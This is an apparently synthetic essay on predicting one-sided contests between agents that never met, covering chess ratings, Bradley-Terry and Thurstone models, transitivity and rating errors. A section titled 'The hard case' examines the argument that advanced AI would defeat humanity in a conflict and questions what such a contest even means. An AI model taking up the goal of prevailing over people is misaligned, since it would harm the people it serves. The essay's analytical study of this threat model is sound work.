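# Predicting that one agent would dominate another it has never faced

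## What it means to predict a contest that has never been played

People often predict the result of a contest between two sides that have never met, as bookmakers do when a cup draw pairs clubs from different leagues. Usually they predict only that one side is somewhat more likely to win, but sometimes they make the much stronger prediction that one side would win almost every time.

The best-known example comes from chess. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish, a leading chess program, a rating of about 3700. The highest rating any human has held is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014, according to Guinness World Records. Under the usual rating formula, that 818-point gap means odds of roughly 100 to 1 in the program's favour.

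The two have never played a long match, so that figure does not come from the results of one. In a 2016 interview with Prevezanos, *World chess champion*, Carlsen said that he had never wanted a public game against a computer and that he "wouldn't stand a chance". Nine years later, a podcaster asked him whether he could beat his phone at its highest level, and he answered, "No, no chance" (Onmanorama, 2025). The last major match between a world champion and a machine was in 2006 and involved a different champion and a different program. Vladimir Kramnik lost it 2–4 to Deep Fritz, as FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records.

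So the confidence has to come from other evidence. Engines were already beating champions twenty years ago, and newer engines have gone on beating older ones. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, from January 2026, 521 points above Stockfish 8, from 2016, at the fastest time limit. Carlsen also analyses his games with engines and sees daily what they find that he misses. The conclusion is almost certainly right, but it rests on a chain of comparisons. In a less familiar setting, one comparison in a similar chain could be wrong without anyone noticing.

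### The terms

An *agent* is anything that makes the choices for one side, such as a person, a program, a team, or a crowd that votes on each move. A *contest* is an event with rules and a result, for example one game of chess with fifteen minutes on each player's clock.

A *head-to-head record* is the set of results from contests that two agents played directly against each other. For example, in De Billoëz's forum thread *Real engine ELO* (2026), John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby, posted the results of 648 games between Stockfish 11 and the older Stockfish 10, both allowed the same amount of computation per move. Version 11 won 123, drew 475 and lost 50.

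The *win probability* is the chance that one agent beats another in a contest with stated rules, with a draw counted as half a win. From Kominek's games, the estimate for Stockfish 11 is (123 + 237.5) / 648, or 55.6%, although it won only 19% of them outright. Because chess has draws, lecture notes from a 2024 University at Buffalo course, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data*, use the term "points expectation" instead.

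*Odds* are the win probability divided by one minus that probability. A win probability of 75% gives odds of 3 to 1, and Stockfish 11's 55.6% gives about 5 to 4. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for an even contest, 1.10 for a 75% favourite and 4.60 for a 99% favourite. Log-odds are useful for claims that one side would nearly always win, because differences between percentages near 100% look small even when they matter. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the underdog's share to a tenth, and in log-odds it is a slightly bigger step than going from 50% to 90%.

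An *indirect comparison* estimates how A would do against C from results in which they did not play each other. Kominek had made one before he collected the direct games. Many engine versions first played one another at low computing budgets, which put them all on one scale. Above that level, each version played only copies of itself with larger or smaller budgets, and he chained those results to rate it at higher budgets. Stockfish 10 beat its own slower copies by wider margins than Stockfish 11 did, so it ended up with the higher rating. When the two played each other at the top budget, Stockfish 11 came out ahead. Kominek called the earlier figure a "phony-rating". His arithmetic was correct, but the results against weaker copies were a poor guide to the match between the two versions.

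A *rating* is a single number for each agent, and the difference between two agents' ratings predicts the win probability. On the common chess scale, a player at 1950 should score about 76% against a player at 1750. The rating estimates a *latent ability*, an unobserved quantity inferred from results on contests or test items, as a teacher infers a pupil's grasp of algebra from an exam. The Buffalo notes call it "mojo". Arpad Elo, who devised the chess system, recognized that such inferences are imprecise. He compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork on rough water with a yardstick tied to a rope swaying in the wind.

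*Transitivity* means that if A is the favourite against B, and B against C, then A is the favourite against C. If Carlsen is the favourite against an international master, and the master against a keen club player, few people would hesitate to favour Carlsen against the club player. In a *cycle*, A is the favourite against B, B against C, and C against A. Three rock-paper-scissors players form a cycle if one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. No set of ratings can describe them, because each player would need a higher rating than the one they beat.

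### Three claims that sound alike

"A would beat C" can mean at least three things, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The weakest prediction is that A is the favourite. The Buffalo notes give an example from American football, where forecasters have borrowed Elo's method. The Kansas City Chiefs, rated 1722, have about a 53% chance of beating the Buffalo Bills, rated 1704. It would be foolish to bet everything you own on the Chiefs at those odds, and a Bills win would prove nothing about the ratings.

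A stronger claim is that A would nearly always win. Even the best team in that league falls a little short of this against the worst, losing about 1 in 20 such games according to the notes. People who make the stronger claim have in mind cases like Stockfish against Carlsen, at roughly 99%.

The strongest claim is that A would nearly always beat C, even if C prepared specifically for A and started with more resources. A rating gap alone does not show this, because ratings usually come from games in which both sides start with equal resources and neither has spent six months studying the other.

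The chess engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in November 2020 while starting each game two pawns down. Earlier that year it had started a knight down against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, a much lower-rated player, and lost 5–1. A knight is worth about three pawns, so Komodo's dominance over grandmasters did not extend to a handicap about one pawn larger than the one it overcame against Nakamura.

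The effect of preparation is harder to isolate. Garry Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent games before he lost to it 3½–2½ in 1997. Kramnik had a frozen copy of Deep Fritz to practise on for several months before their 2002 match, which he drew 4–4. Because the players and programs were different, this is only weak evidence that access helped. Kramnik also had a copy in advance in 2006, when he lost.

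The term *dominance* covers only the two stronger claims. It means that an agent's probability of winning is close to 1 under the stated conditions, even against an opponent who prepares, if the conditions allow preparation. A forecaster can be certain that an agent would win 53% of the time, but that would make the agent a favourite rather than dominant.

### Why the contest has to come first

A win probability belongs to a pair of agents *and* a contest. Change the contest and the number moves, sometimes past 50%.

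The time limit is the plainest example of a condition that a prediction needs to specify. In July 1998 the program Rebel 10 played eight games against Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world. Rebel won the six fast games by 4.5–1.5 (Rediff, *Speedy rebel blitzes Anand*, 1998), and Anand won the two slow games by 1.5–0.5 (Rediff, *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess*, 1998). Two games are very few, and Anand's win and draw could be luck. Even so, the question of which was "better at chess" was incomplete without a time limit.

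The rules matter as much, including the starting position. The essay on Stockfish describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can never break through, while Black just moves the king back and forth. A beginner can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. People would beat the engine in a contest of judging such positions, but the positions are rare in full games from the normal start, so the weakness hardly ever affects its results.

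Ratings also depend on the conditions of play. Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 18 at 3553 when each side gets eight seconds for the game plus a small increment per move, and at 3665 when each gets a little over two minutes. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same version at 3829 in one variant that shuffles the starting pieces and at 4093 in another. Compared with Carlsen's 2882, these ratings imply odds in Stockfish's favor ranging from about 48 to 1 to more than 1,000 to 1. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the engине ratings come from engines playing each other. Pohl (2026), who runs another such list, now calls his figures "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine chess no longer has realistic human numbers.

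The same estimate of two players' strength can support opposite predictions, depending on what counts as winning and how many games they play. If the 100-to-1 estimate is right, Carlsen would score one point in 101 games, and the essay's guess is that this point would almost certainly come from two draws. If he has to win a game, then, his chances are close to nil. If he needs only one draw, he has about a 2% chance per game and, assuming the games are independent, about an even chance over 35 games.

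A prediction also depends on who is on each side. A crowd with a day to think about each move is a different agent from its typical member, and the member's rating is a poor guide to how well the crowd will play. In 2025 Carlsen played one game on Chess.com against everybody who cared to join, with the crowd voting on its moves and each side given 24 hours a move. Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin, according to LatestLY (2025), but he drew after 32 moves against more than 143,000 people, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Such crowds can still lose. The year before, Anand had checkmated a crowd of around 70,000, as Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*.

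### The hard case

Some people who write about artificial intelligence claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems would defeat humanity in a conflict. The essay on Stockfish supports this claim with an analogy to chess. Its author expects that an AI could stay worse than people at some tasks and still win a fight for control of the future, just as Stockfish misjudges certain positions and wins anyway. This is the hardest case for indirect prediction, as a comparison with chess shows.

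| What has to be stated | Stockfish against Carlsen | AI against humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The laws of chess | None agreed |
| Time | A clock, set in advance | Anything from days to decades |
| Starting resources | Sixteen pieces each | Unequal, and different in every scenario |
| Number of attempts | As many as someone will pay for | Perhaps one |
| What counts as winning | Checkmate, resignation or time | Extinction, lasting loss of control, or something short of either |
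| Who is on each side | One program, one man | One system or many; people alone, or people with AI systems of their own |

The two agents have never competed and may do so only once, so there is no head-to-head record and no prospect of building one. A 90% probability that AI would win therefore expresses how confident someone is, or ought to be, given the evidence, rather than a frequency of nine wins in ten contests. That confidence can be reasonable or unreasonable, but one result will not establish which.

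Without agreed rules, it is also hard to tell what people disagree about. One person may picture a single program on a rented server, with the world's governments alerted and the power switch within reach, while another pictures millions of copies that already run factories, banks and armies when the conflict starts. If the first person puts the chance of an AI victory at 1% and the second at 95%, the whole difference may come from their picturing different contests.

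In scenarios set early in the development of AI systems, people begin with nearly all the physical resources and may have years of warning. The claim that AI would nearly always win despite that disadvantage is the strongest of the three kinds of claim, and evidence that AI systems outscore people on equal terms is not enough to support it. In scenarios set later, after people have handed over much of what they controlled, the argument might need only the weaker form of dominance, but it must also explain how the handover happened.

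### The order of work

Here is one way to carefully assess any claim that A would dominate C, whether the two are chess players or less familiar agents.

1. Write the contest down, in enough detail that two people who disagree about the outcome would accept the same result as settling it. Note which of the three claims is at stake.
2. Find opponents that both A and C have faced, and work out a win probability from those results.
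3. Spell out what that calculation assumed about transitivity, and what would survive if the assumption were weaker.
4. Test the assumption on agents in the same game that did meet, and count the cycles.
5. If A is a machine and C is human, find out what ties their two scales together, and how long ago anyone checked.
6. Where games are scarce, turn to test scores and to the quality of individual moves, and ask whether they measure the same thing in both agents.
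7. Suppose that C, or someone working for C, studies A closely and searches for an exploit, a strategy that beats A without being strong in general.
8. Look for odds matches, in which the stronger side starts with fewer resources, and see how much A can give away before it starts to lose.
9. Check how earlier predictions of this indirect kind turned out once the two sides finally played.
10. Only then take up the argument that AI would defeat humanity, and ask of each step which of these methods, if any, supports it.
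11. List the observations that would make the claim more or less likely, preferably before going to look for them.

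## Estimating a win probability from common opponents

Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games and B beats C in 75% of theirs, but A and C have never played. The standard estimate, based on their common opponent B, is that A would beat C 90% of the time. A is a 3-to-1 favourite against B and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, and multiplying these odds gives 9 to 1.

Multiplying odds needs a justification, and a survey by Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describes one from a 1983 paper by Jech. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and each pair plays once. If A beats B and B beats C, count that as a win for A over C, which happens 56.25% of the time (75% of 75%). If B beats A and C beats B, count that as a win for C over A, which happens 6.25% of the time (25% of 25%). Ignoring the other combinations, the counted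 wins favour A by 9 to 1, exactly what multiplying the two odds of 3 to 1 gives. Jech believed this was the only correct way to compare teams that had not all met, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument makes the rule seem natural, but the rule would still overestimate A's chances if C had a style that troubled only A.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so the estimate assumes *additivity*, meaning that log-odds add up along a chain of opponents. This assumption is stronger than transitivity, which is not enough to estimate a probability. Weaker assumptions support weaker predictions. Medical statisticians make a similar calculation when they compare two drugs that have each been tested against a placebo but not against each other.

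### One model on two scales

If log-odds add up along every chain, a single number per player is enough to predict every pairing. In the *Bradley-Terry model* that number is a positive "strength", written s, and the win probability is a player's share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If C has a strength of 1, B a strength of 3 and A a strength of 9, then B beats C with probability 3/4, A beats B with probability 9/12, and A beats C with probability 9/10. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 10, 30 and 90 would give the same probabilities.

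Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. Define a rating as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, and the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. A 75% win probability corresponds to a gap of 190.85 points, according to Wise (2021), *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*. C, B and A therefore sit at about 0, 191 and 382. The strengths triple at each step while the ratings rise by equal amounts, which is the main attraction of the scale. The 400 is a convenience: it makes 200 points, which chess players already thought of as one class of player, worth odds of about 3 to 1, as the University at Buffalo notes explain.

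Ernst Zermelo first published the model in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). He wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. According to Mark Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo tried the model on the New York tournament of 1924. Almost everyone then overlooked the paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, with an example comparing roast pork from pigs on different diets, and Bradley later credited Zermelo in his survey *Paired Comparisons* (1982).

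Arpad Elo developed his system from 1959, apparently also without knowing of Zermelo. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), he writes that a rating system may have to compare players "who never met in direct competition".

### Thurstone's version, and where the two part company

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a closely related model in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He was studying how people compare things like handwriting samples or weights. In his model, the impression a sample makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve, and the observer prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at the time. In a game, the impression corresponds to a player's form on the day. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, everyone's form varies by the same amount.

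In Thurstone's model, gaps between players add up in standard deviations instead of log-odds. A 75% win probability means a gap of 0.674 standard deviations of the difference in form. Two such gaps add up to 1.349, which on the normal curve gives A a 91.1% chance of beating C, compared with 90% under Bradley-Terry.

Elo built his system on the normal curve. His printed table gives 75% for a rating gap of 189 to 197 points and 91% for a gap of 375 to 391. The formula now named after him is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the US Chess Federation was using in 2020, according to Wise.

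The choice between the two models greatly affects estimates for lopsided contests, such as the underdog's chance at the end of a chain in which each agent beats the next 75% of the time, but hardly affects estimates for close ones. Bradley cites a 1958 comparison on test data about typewriter carbon paper, in which the two models gave very similar results.

| Links in the chain | Underdog's chance, Bradley-Terry | Underdog's chance, Thurstone |
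|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 46 |
| 5 | 1 in 244 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 130 billion |

Stockfish is rated 818 points above Carlsen. A normal curve with the spread Elo assumed gives odds of about 520 to 1 in Stockfish's favor, while the Bradley-Terry curve gives about 110 to 1. Elo's own table rounds the win probability to 100% for any gap above 735 points.

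There is some reason to prefer the more cautious curve. Elo acknowledged that in long series of scientific measurements, large errors turn up more often than the normal curve predicts. If form varies in the same way, upsets should be more common than Thurstone's model implies.

The choice of model also depends on what produces a result. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh that treats a performance as the product of many small influences. Thurstone's model follows if the performance is the average of those influences, and Bradley-Terry follows if it is the best of them. Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, gives a toy example of the second kind, in which each player draws some random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two thirds of the time, and one with nine times as many wins 90%.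 Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power also won about two thirds of its games. He treats the match as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

Case V also assumes that all players are equally variable. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone instead considered three specimens, each 1.5 times as variable as the one before. B beats A in 71% of comparisons and C beats B in 71%, but the gap in scale value is larger between B and C than between A and B. C would then beat A about 84.5% of the time, whereas Case V predicts 86.6%.

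### Fitting many results at once

Real records usually connect A to C through several chains of opponents, which give slightly different estimates. The usual solution is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed results as probable as possible.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product in which tasters never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other.

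| Pair | Comparisons | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 140 | 28 to 112 |
| 1 against 3 | 54 | 15 to 39 |
| 1 against 4 | 57 | 23 to 34 |
| 2 against 3 | 63 | 46 to 17 |
| 2 against 4 | 58 | 47 to 11 |
| 3 against 4 | 0 | none |

The calculation starts by giving every version the same strength, 0.25. It then computes a new strength for each version by dividing its total wins by a sum with one term per opponent. Each term is the number of comparisons between the two versions divided by their combined strength. Rescaling the new strengths to add up to 1 puts version 2 at 0.41. Another round raises it to 0.47, and after about ten rounds the strengths stop changing at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. At that point each version's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

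The fitted model predicts that tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4 about 62% of the time, or 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143). Using only version 2 as the common opponent would give 61%, and using only version 1 would give 64%. The fitted estimate falls between them because it uses both. The 95% interval is wide, from about 48% to 74%, so the data don't quite establish that version 3 is the favourite.

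The agreement between the routes is a check on additivity. Bradley's formal test compares the fitted model with one that gives every pair its own free probability, and here it gives no reason to doubt the simpler model. In his experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits well. When it fails, it is often because one product has a characteristic the others lack, which changes how people judge it. The model could well fail for the same reason when one player is a machine and the rest are human.

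The fit also ignores which opponents each player beat. For a given schedule, the estimated strengths depend only on the players' win totals. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each player has one win and all three get equal ratings, and reversing all three results would not change the ratings. The games behind an orderly rating list can therefore contain cycles, which are visible only in the individual results.

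### The Elo update

A full fit uses the entire record every time. Elo wanted something a tournament official could work out by hand, so his system adjusts the old rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how many points one game is worth. When Elo wrote, it was normally 10 in international chess and 32 in the United States.

His own example is the Hungarian grandmaster Lajos Portisch, who entered the 1975 Wijk aan Zee tournament rated 2635. Adding up his chances against each of his fifteen opponents gives an expected score of 9.66. He scored 10.5, which is 0.84 more, and so gained 8.4 points. Based on those fifteen games alone, his rating would be 2676. The update moves his rating only part of the way there because it also gives weight to his earlier results.

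The Elo update can give a different prediction from a full fit because it doesn't reassess past games and it gives recent ones more weight. If A beat B last year and B later turns out to have been much stronger than anyone thought, a full fit raises A's rating, but the Elo update doesn't. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for people, who improve and decline, but less sense for a fixed version of a program.

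The update also overshoots because it compares a whole batch of results with the old rating's predictions, even though the new rating would have made the same results less surprising. In Wise's example, a player starts level with his opponents at 1250 and wins 65% of his games, which should raise his rating by about 108 points. With the large multiplier Wise uses, a batch of four games raises it to 1320, but a batch of 400 raises it to 8210. Even with a multiplier (K) of 10, those 400 games would add 600 points. Elo knew about the problem and advised splitting long events into shorter ones.

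*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) treats each Elo update as a step towards the maximum-likelihood fit. Because the steps never shrink, the ratings keep fluctuating and stay slightly biased even in the long run. But if the steps are small and the players' real strengths stay fixed, each player's average rating over time comes close to their true strength. A rating averaged over many updates is therefore a safer input for an indirect comparison than the latest one.

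### When one side has never lost

All of these methods have trouble rating a player who wins every game. Raising that player's estimated strength always improves the model's fit to a perfect record, so the best fit is an infinite strength.

Lester Ford worked out in 1957 when a finite answer exists. Butler and Whelan (2000), *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, express his condition in terms of teams, requiring that the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between the groups. For a particular pair, A and C, they look for chains of wins, in which one team beat a second, the second beat a third, and so on. If chains run in both directions between A and C, the fitted probability that A wins is strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only from A to C, it is exactly 1. If no chain connects the two in either direction, the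 data are compatible with any probability.

If a set of chess engines has won every game against a set of human players, the fitted rating gap between the two groups is infinite, no matter how carefully the humans have ranked themselves or how many millions of games the engines have played against one another. Comparisons within each group are still valid. One draw between the groups would make the gap finite, but the estimate would then depend heavily on that draw. In a 100-game match, 99 wins and one draw give a gap of about 920 points, and changing one more win to a draw lowers it to about 798.

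Switching to Thurstone's model doesn't help, because the estimate doesn't exist there either, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out. One remedy the paper describes is to add a small fraction of a win to each side's record. That produces a ranking, but the size of the gap depends on the fraction. After 20 wins in 20 games, adding half a win to each side gives a gap of 645 points, adding a tenth gives 921, and adding a hundredth gives 1,320.

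Glickman explains that Bayesian methods, which start from a prior guess about the range of strengths, also always give an answer. When an agent is unbeaten, though, the upper end of that answer comes from the prior guess.

An unbeaten record does support a lower bound on the true win probability. In the earlier example of 20 wins in 20 games, a player with an 83.2% chance per game would win all 20 about 2.5% of the time. That makes 83% the lower end of the usual two-sided 95% interval, which corresponds to a gap of about 277 Elo points. (A one-sided 95% bound would be 86%, or 317 points.) The record sets no upper limit on the gap, which could be 300 points or 3,000.

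| Games, all won | Lower bound on win probability | Lower bound on Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 277 |
| 100 | 96.4% | 570 |
| 368 | 99% | 798 |
| about 3,700 | 99.9% | 1,200 |

Establishing a 99% win probability by direct play takes 368 straight wins, and establishing 99.9% takes ten times as many. These figures assume that the games are independent. If a program plays the same way every time and its opponent falls into the same trap 20 times, those wins provide closer to one game's worth of evidence than 20.

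Unbeaten records are also most common where the gaps are largest. A player with a 99% chance of winning each game will go 100 games without a loss about 37% of the time. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) cites an earlier proof that a finite estimate is likely to exist when there are enough comparisons and the range of strengths is fairly small. Claims of dominance concern lopsided pairings, so a finite rating gap in such a claim often comes from intermediate opponents or from a prior.

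### How error grows along a chain

Intermediate opponents help because games between more evenly matched agents are more informative. The standard error of the log-odds from n games is roughly 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the win probability. For 100 games with a 75% win probability, the standard error is 0.231, or 40 Elo points.

If each link is estimated from different games, the errors are independent, and the standard error of the total grows with the square root of the number of links. It is 57 points for two links and 127 for ten. In the example at the start, with 100 games for each link, A's predicted lead over C is 382 points, plus or minus 111 at the 95% level. A's estimated 90% chance of beating C therefore has a range of about 83% to 94%.

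A direct match of 100 games at 90% would give a standard error of 58 points, about the same as the chain's 57, although the chain used twice as many games. For very unequal players, a chain is much more precise than a direct match, provided that the model is right. Ten links at 75% add up to about 1,900 points, and 1,000 games spread along them give a standard error of 127. If the players at the two ends played those 1,000 games against each other, the stronger one would almost certainly win them all, and the result would give only a lower bound on the gap.

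Ordinary Elo ignores this uncertainty and treats every rating as equally precise. Glickman (2000), *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this the system's fundamental weakness. His Glicko systems give each rating a margin of error, which shrinks as a player completes more games and grows while the player is inactive. Larger margins move the prediction closer to 50%. A newcomer's margin is usually 350 points, so a newcomer rated 382 points below a well-established player is expected to lose about 81% of the time instead of 90%.

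TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching players in online games, also stores an average and a margin for each player. It uses the normal curve, as Thurstone did, and can handle teams.

Neither system's error margins include the possibility that additivity is false or that the curve has the wrong shape. At the end of the ten-link chain, the Bradley-Terry odds could be between about 14,000 to 1 and 250,000 to 1 when only sampling error is counted. Thurstone's curve gives odds of 130 billion to 1 from the same results.

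Errors in the same direction are worse than random ones because they add up in full. If every link overstates the rating gap by 20 points, perhaps because each program is unusually good at beating its immediate predecessor, ten links overstate it by 200. Playing more games won't reduce this error, which is a particular concern for long chains of successive versions, like the one that connects the Go program KataGo to human ratings.

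## What follows from each assumption about transitivity

In the example with two links of 75%, the 90% estimate for A against C relies on additivity. Someone who doubts additivity can make a weaker assumption, but can then conclude less from the same games.

| Assumption | What it requires | A's chance against C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A is at least level with C | 50% or more |
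| Strong stochastic transitivity | A does at least as well against C as B does | 75% or more |
| Additivity | The log-odds of the two links add up | 90% |

"Stochastic" only means that chance plays a part in the results. The weak condition is ordinary transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) defines the strong condition by a ranking in which a higher agent does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. If A ranks above B, and B beats C 75% of the time, then A must beat C at least 75% of the time.

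A moderate version requires only that A's chance of beating C be at least the lower of A's chance against B and B's chance against C. If both of those are 75%, the minimum is the same 75%. If A beat B 60% of the time and B beat C 90% of the time, the weak condition would give A at least a 50% chance against C, the moderate one at least 60%, and the strong one at least 90%, while additivity would give 93%.

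The difference is much larger for long chains. With ten links of 75%, the underdog's chance is 1 in 59,000 if we assume additivity under the Bradley-Terry model. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the favourite's chance is still only "75% or more", because the bound is the win probability of the most lopsided link, however many links there are. The Bradley-Terry prediction of dominance therefore comes almost entirely from the additivity assumption rather than the games.

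For anyone who accepts the strong condition but not additivity, one lopsided link therefore supports a stronger prediction than many moderate ones. Stockfish 18's 521-point lead over Stockfish 8 corresponds to a win probability of about 95%. If direct games confirmed that figure, and if Stockfish 8 were even a slight favourite against Carlsen, the strong condition would give Stockfish 18 at least a 95% chance against him. This prediction would not require adding ratings, but the condition would have to hold for people and programs together.

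Shah and colleagues cite several studies in which the strong condition held up better than models that assign each option a single number. One, from 1997, found that such models were "soundly rejected", while the strong condition "usually survives scrutiny". This work is mostly from psychology and concerns people's preferences, for example between bitter-sweet solutions, so it is only indirect evidence about competing agents.

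The strong condition is also enough to learn about one pair from other pairs' results. Shah and colleagues show that if every pair meets once, the average squared error of the best estimates is roughly inversely proportional to the number of agents. Under the weak or moderate condition, the worst-case error stays above a fixed level no matter how many agents take part.

### Games without cycles that ratings get wrong

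A game can satisfy even the strong condition without being additive. Shah and colleagues imagine buyers comparing four cars, which travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. Car 1 is also the most comfortable, followed by cars 2, 3 and 4. Buyers always choose a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre than the other. Otherwise, they usually choose the more comfortable one. They choose car 1 over car 2 in 6 of 8 comparisons, car 3 over car 4 in 5 of 8, car 1 over car 3 in 7 of 8, and car 2 over car 4 every time.

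No set of ratings fits these preferences. Buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 more often than car 3 to car 4, so the rating gap between cars 1 and 2 must be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides makes the gap between cars 1 and 3 larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But buyers prefer car 2 to car 4 more often than car 1 to car 3, which requires the opposite. The same contradiction arises with any curve relating rating gap to win probability on which a bigger gap never means a lower probability, so Thurstone's model can't fit these preferences any more than Bradley-Terry can.

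Ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats both of the others equally often, while player 2 beats player 3 by a different margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. If every pair plays 100 games, the expected win totals are 110, 140 and 50. With equal schedules, the fitted ratings rank players in the same order as their win totals, so player 2 ends up 77 points above player 1. The ratings therefore predict that player 1 beats player 2 in 39% of games, but the true figure is 55%.

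This can happen with moderate win rates. If player 1 wins 55% of the time, the order is wrong whenever player 2 beats player 3 more than 65% of the time. If player 1 wins 60% of the time, that threshold rises to 80%, and if player 1 wins at least two thirds of the time, the error cannot occur.

The example violates the strong condition because player 2 does better against player 3 than player 1 does. If the strong condition holds and every pair plays equally often, a higher-ranked player never has a lower expected win total than a lower-ranked one. The fitted ratings therefore cannot reverse the true order, though they can still give poor win probabilities.

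An indirect comparison would also greatly overestimate player 1's chance of beating player 3 here. Multiplying the odds along the chain gives about 96%, but the true chance is 55%.

The error can also go the other way. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. A forecaster who chained the first two results without seeing the third would predict that A beats C only 57% of the time, a nearly even contest.

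Direct games between A and C help less than one might expect. If all three pairs play equally often, the fitted ratings give A about a 78% chance of beating C. Lanctot and colleagues then add copies of B, as might happen when a developer enters many slightly different versions of one program. With ten copies, the predicted chance falls to 63%, because most of the games now involve B and those games dominate the fit.

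### Ratings depend on who plays whom

The copies of B change the ratings without any change in how well anyone plays. Hamilton, Kalenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system*, prove that this can happen in every game that isn't additive. (This is a different Hamilton from the one who surveyed the Bradley-Terry model.)

The paper studies the ratings at which the Elo update produces no change on average. For a fixed schedule that connects all the players, there is exactly one such set of ratings. If log-odds add up perfectly, every connected schedule leads to the same set. If they don't, at least two schedules lead to different sets. The paper attributes this dependence on the schedule to intransitivity, but the proof assumes only that additivity fails, so the result also covers games without cycles.

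The proof uses schedules so sparse that only one chain of opponents connects any two players. The rating gaps then match the log-odds for every pair that plays, and the gap between two players who don't meet is the sum of the log-odds along their chain. If additivity fails, two chains between the same players can have different sums, so schedules built around those chains give different ratings.

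In a small example with Lanctot's three agents, suppose that only two of the three pairs ever play, and that they play enough games to reveal their true win probabilities.

| Pairs that play | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| A–B and A–C | 35 | 347 | 382 |
| A–C and B–C | 368 | 14 | 382 |

With the second schedule, B's 347-point lead over C implies a win probability of 88%, but B beats C only 52% of the time. The third schedule produces a similar error for A and B. The agents rank in the same order under every schedule, but A's lead over C ranges from 49 to 382 points.

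If there is a cycle, the order can change too. Hamilton and colleagues simulate three rock-paper-scissors players who each choose a different favourite move 90% of the time and each of the other two moves 5% of the time. A coin toss settles ties. The paper player beats the rock player, the scissors player beats the paper player, and the rock player beats the scissors player, each 86% of the time.

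In one schedule, 80% of the games are between rock and paper, and the other two pairs get 10% each. The ratings settle with paper 236 points above rock and scissors halfway between them. In the other schedule, 80% of the games are between rock and scissors, and rock ends up 236 points above scissors with paper in the middle. Rock moves from last to first because the mix of opponents changed. The first set of ratings also implies that paper has a 66% chance of beating scissors, but paper loses 86% of those games.

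Real schedules are rarely balanced. Organisers often pair players with similar ratings because close games are more interesting. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ratings may never settle when pairings depend on them. The rating gap between two players far apart on a list can therefore reflect how players were paired as well as how strong they are.

### Cycles from independent performances

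The cycle in rock-paper-scissors exists because each move defeats a particular other move. In Thurstone's model, each player's performance is independent of the opponent's, and the better performance on the day wins. His bell curves rule out cycles because the player with the higher average is always the favourite, but in 1959 Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła pointed out that other distributions allow them.

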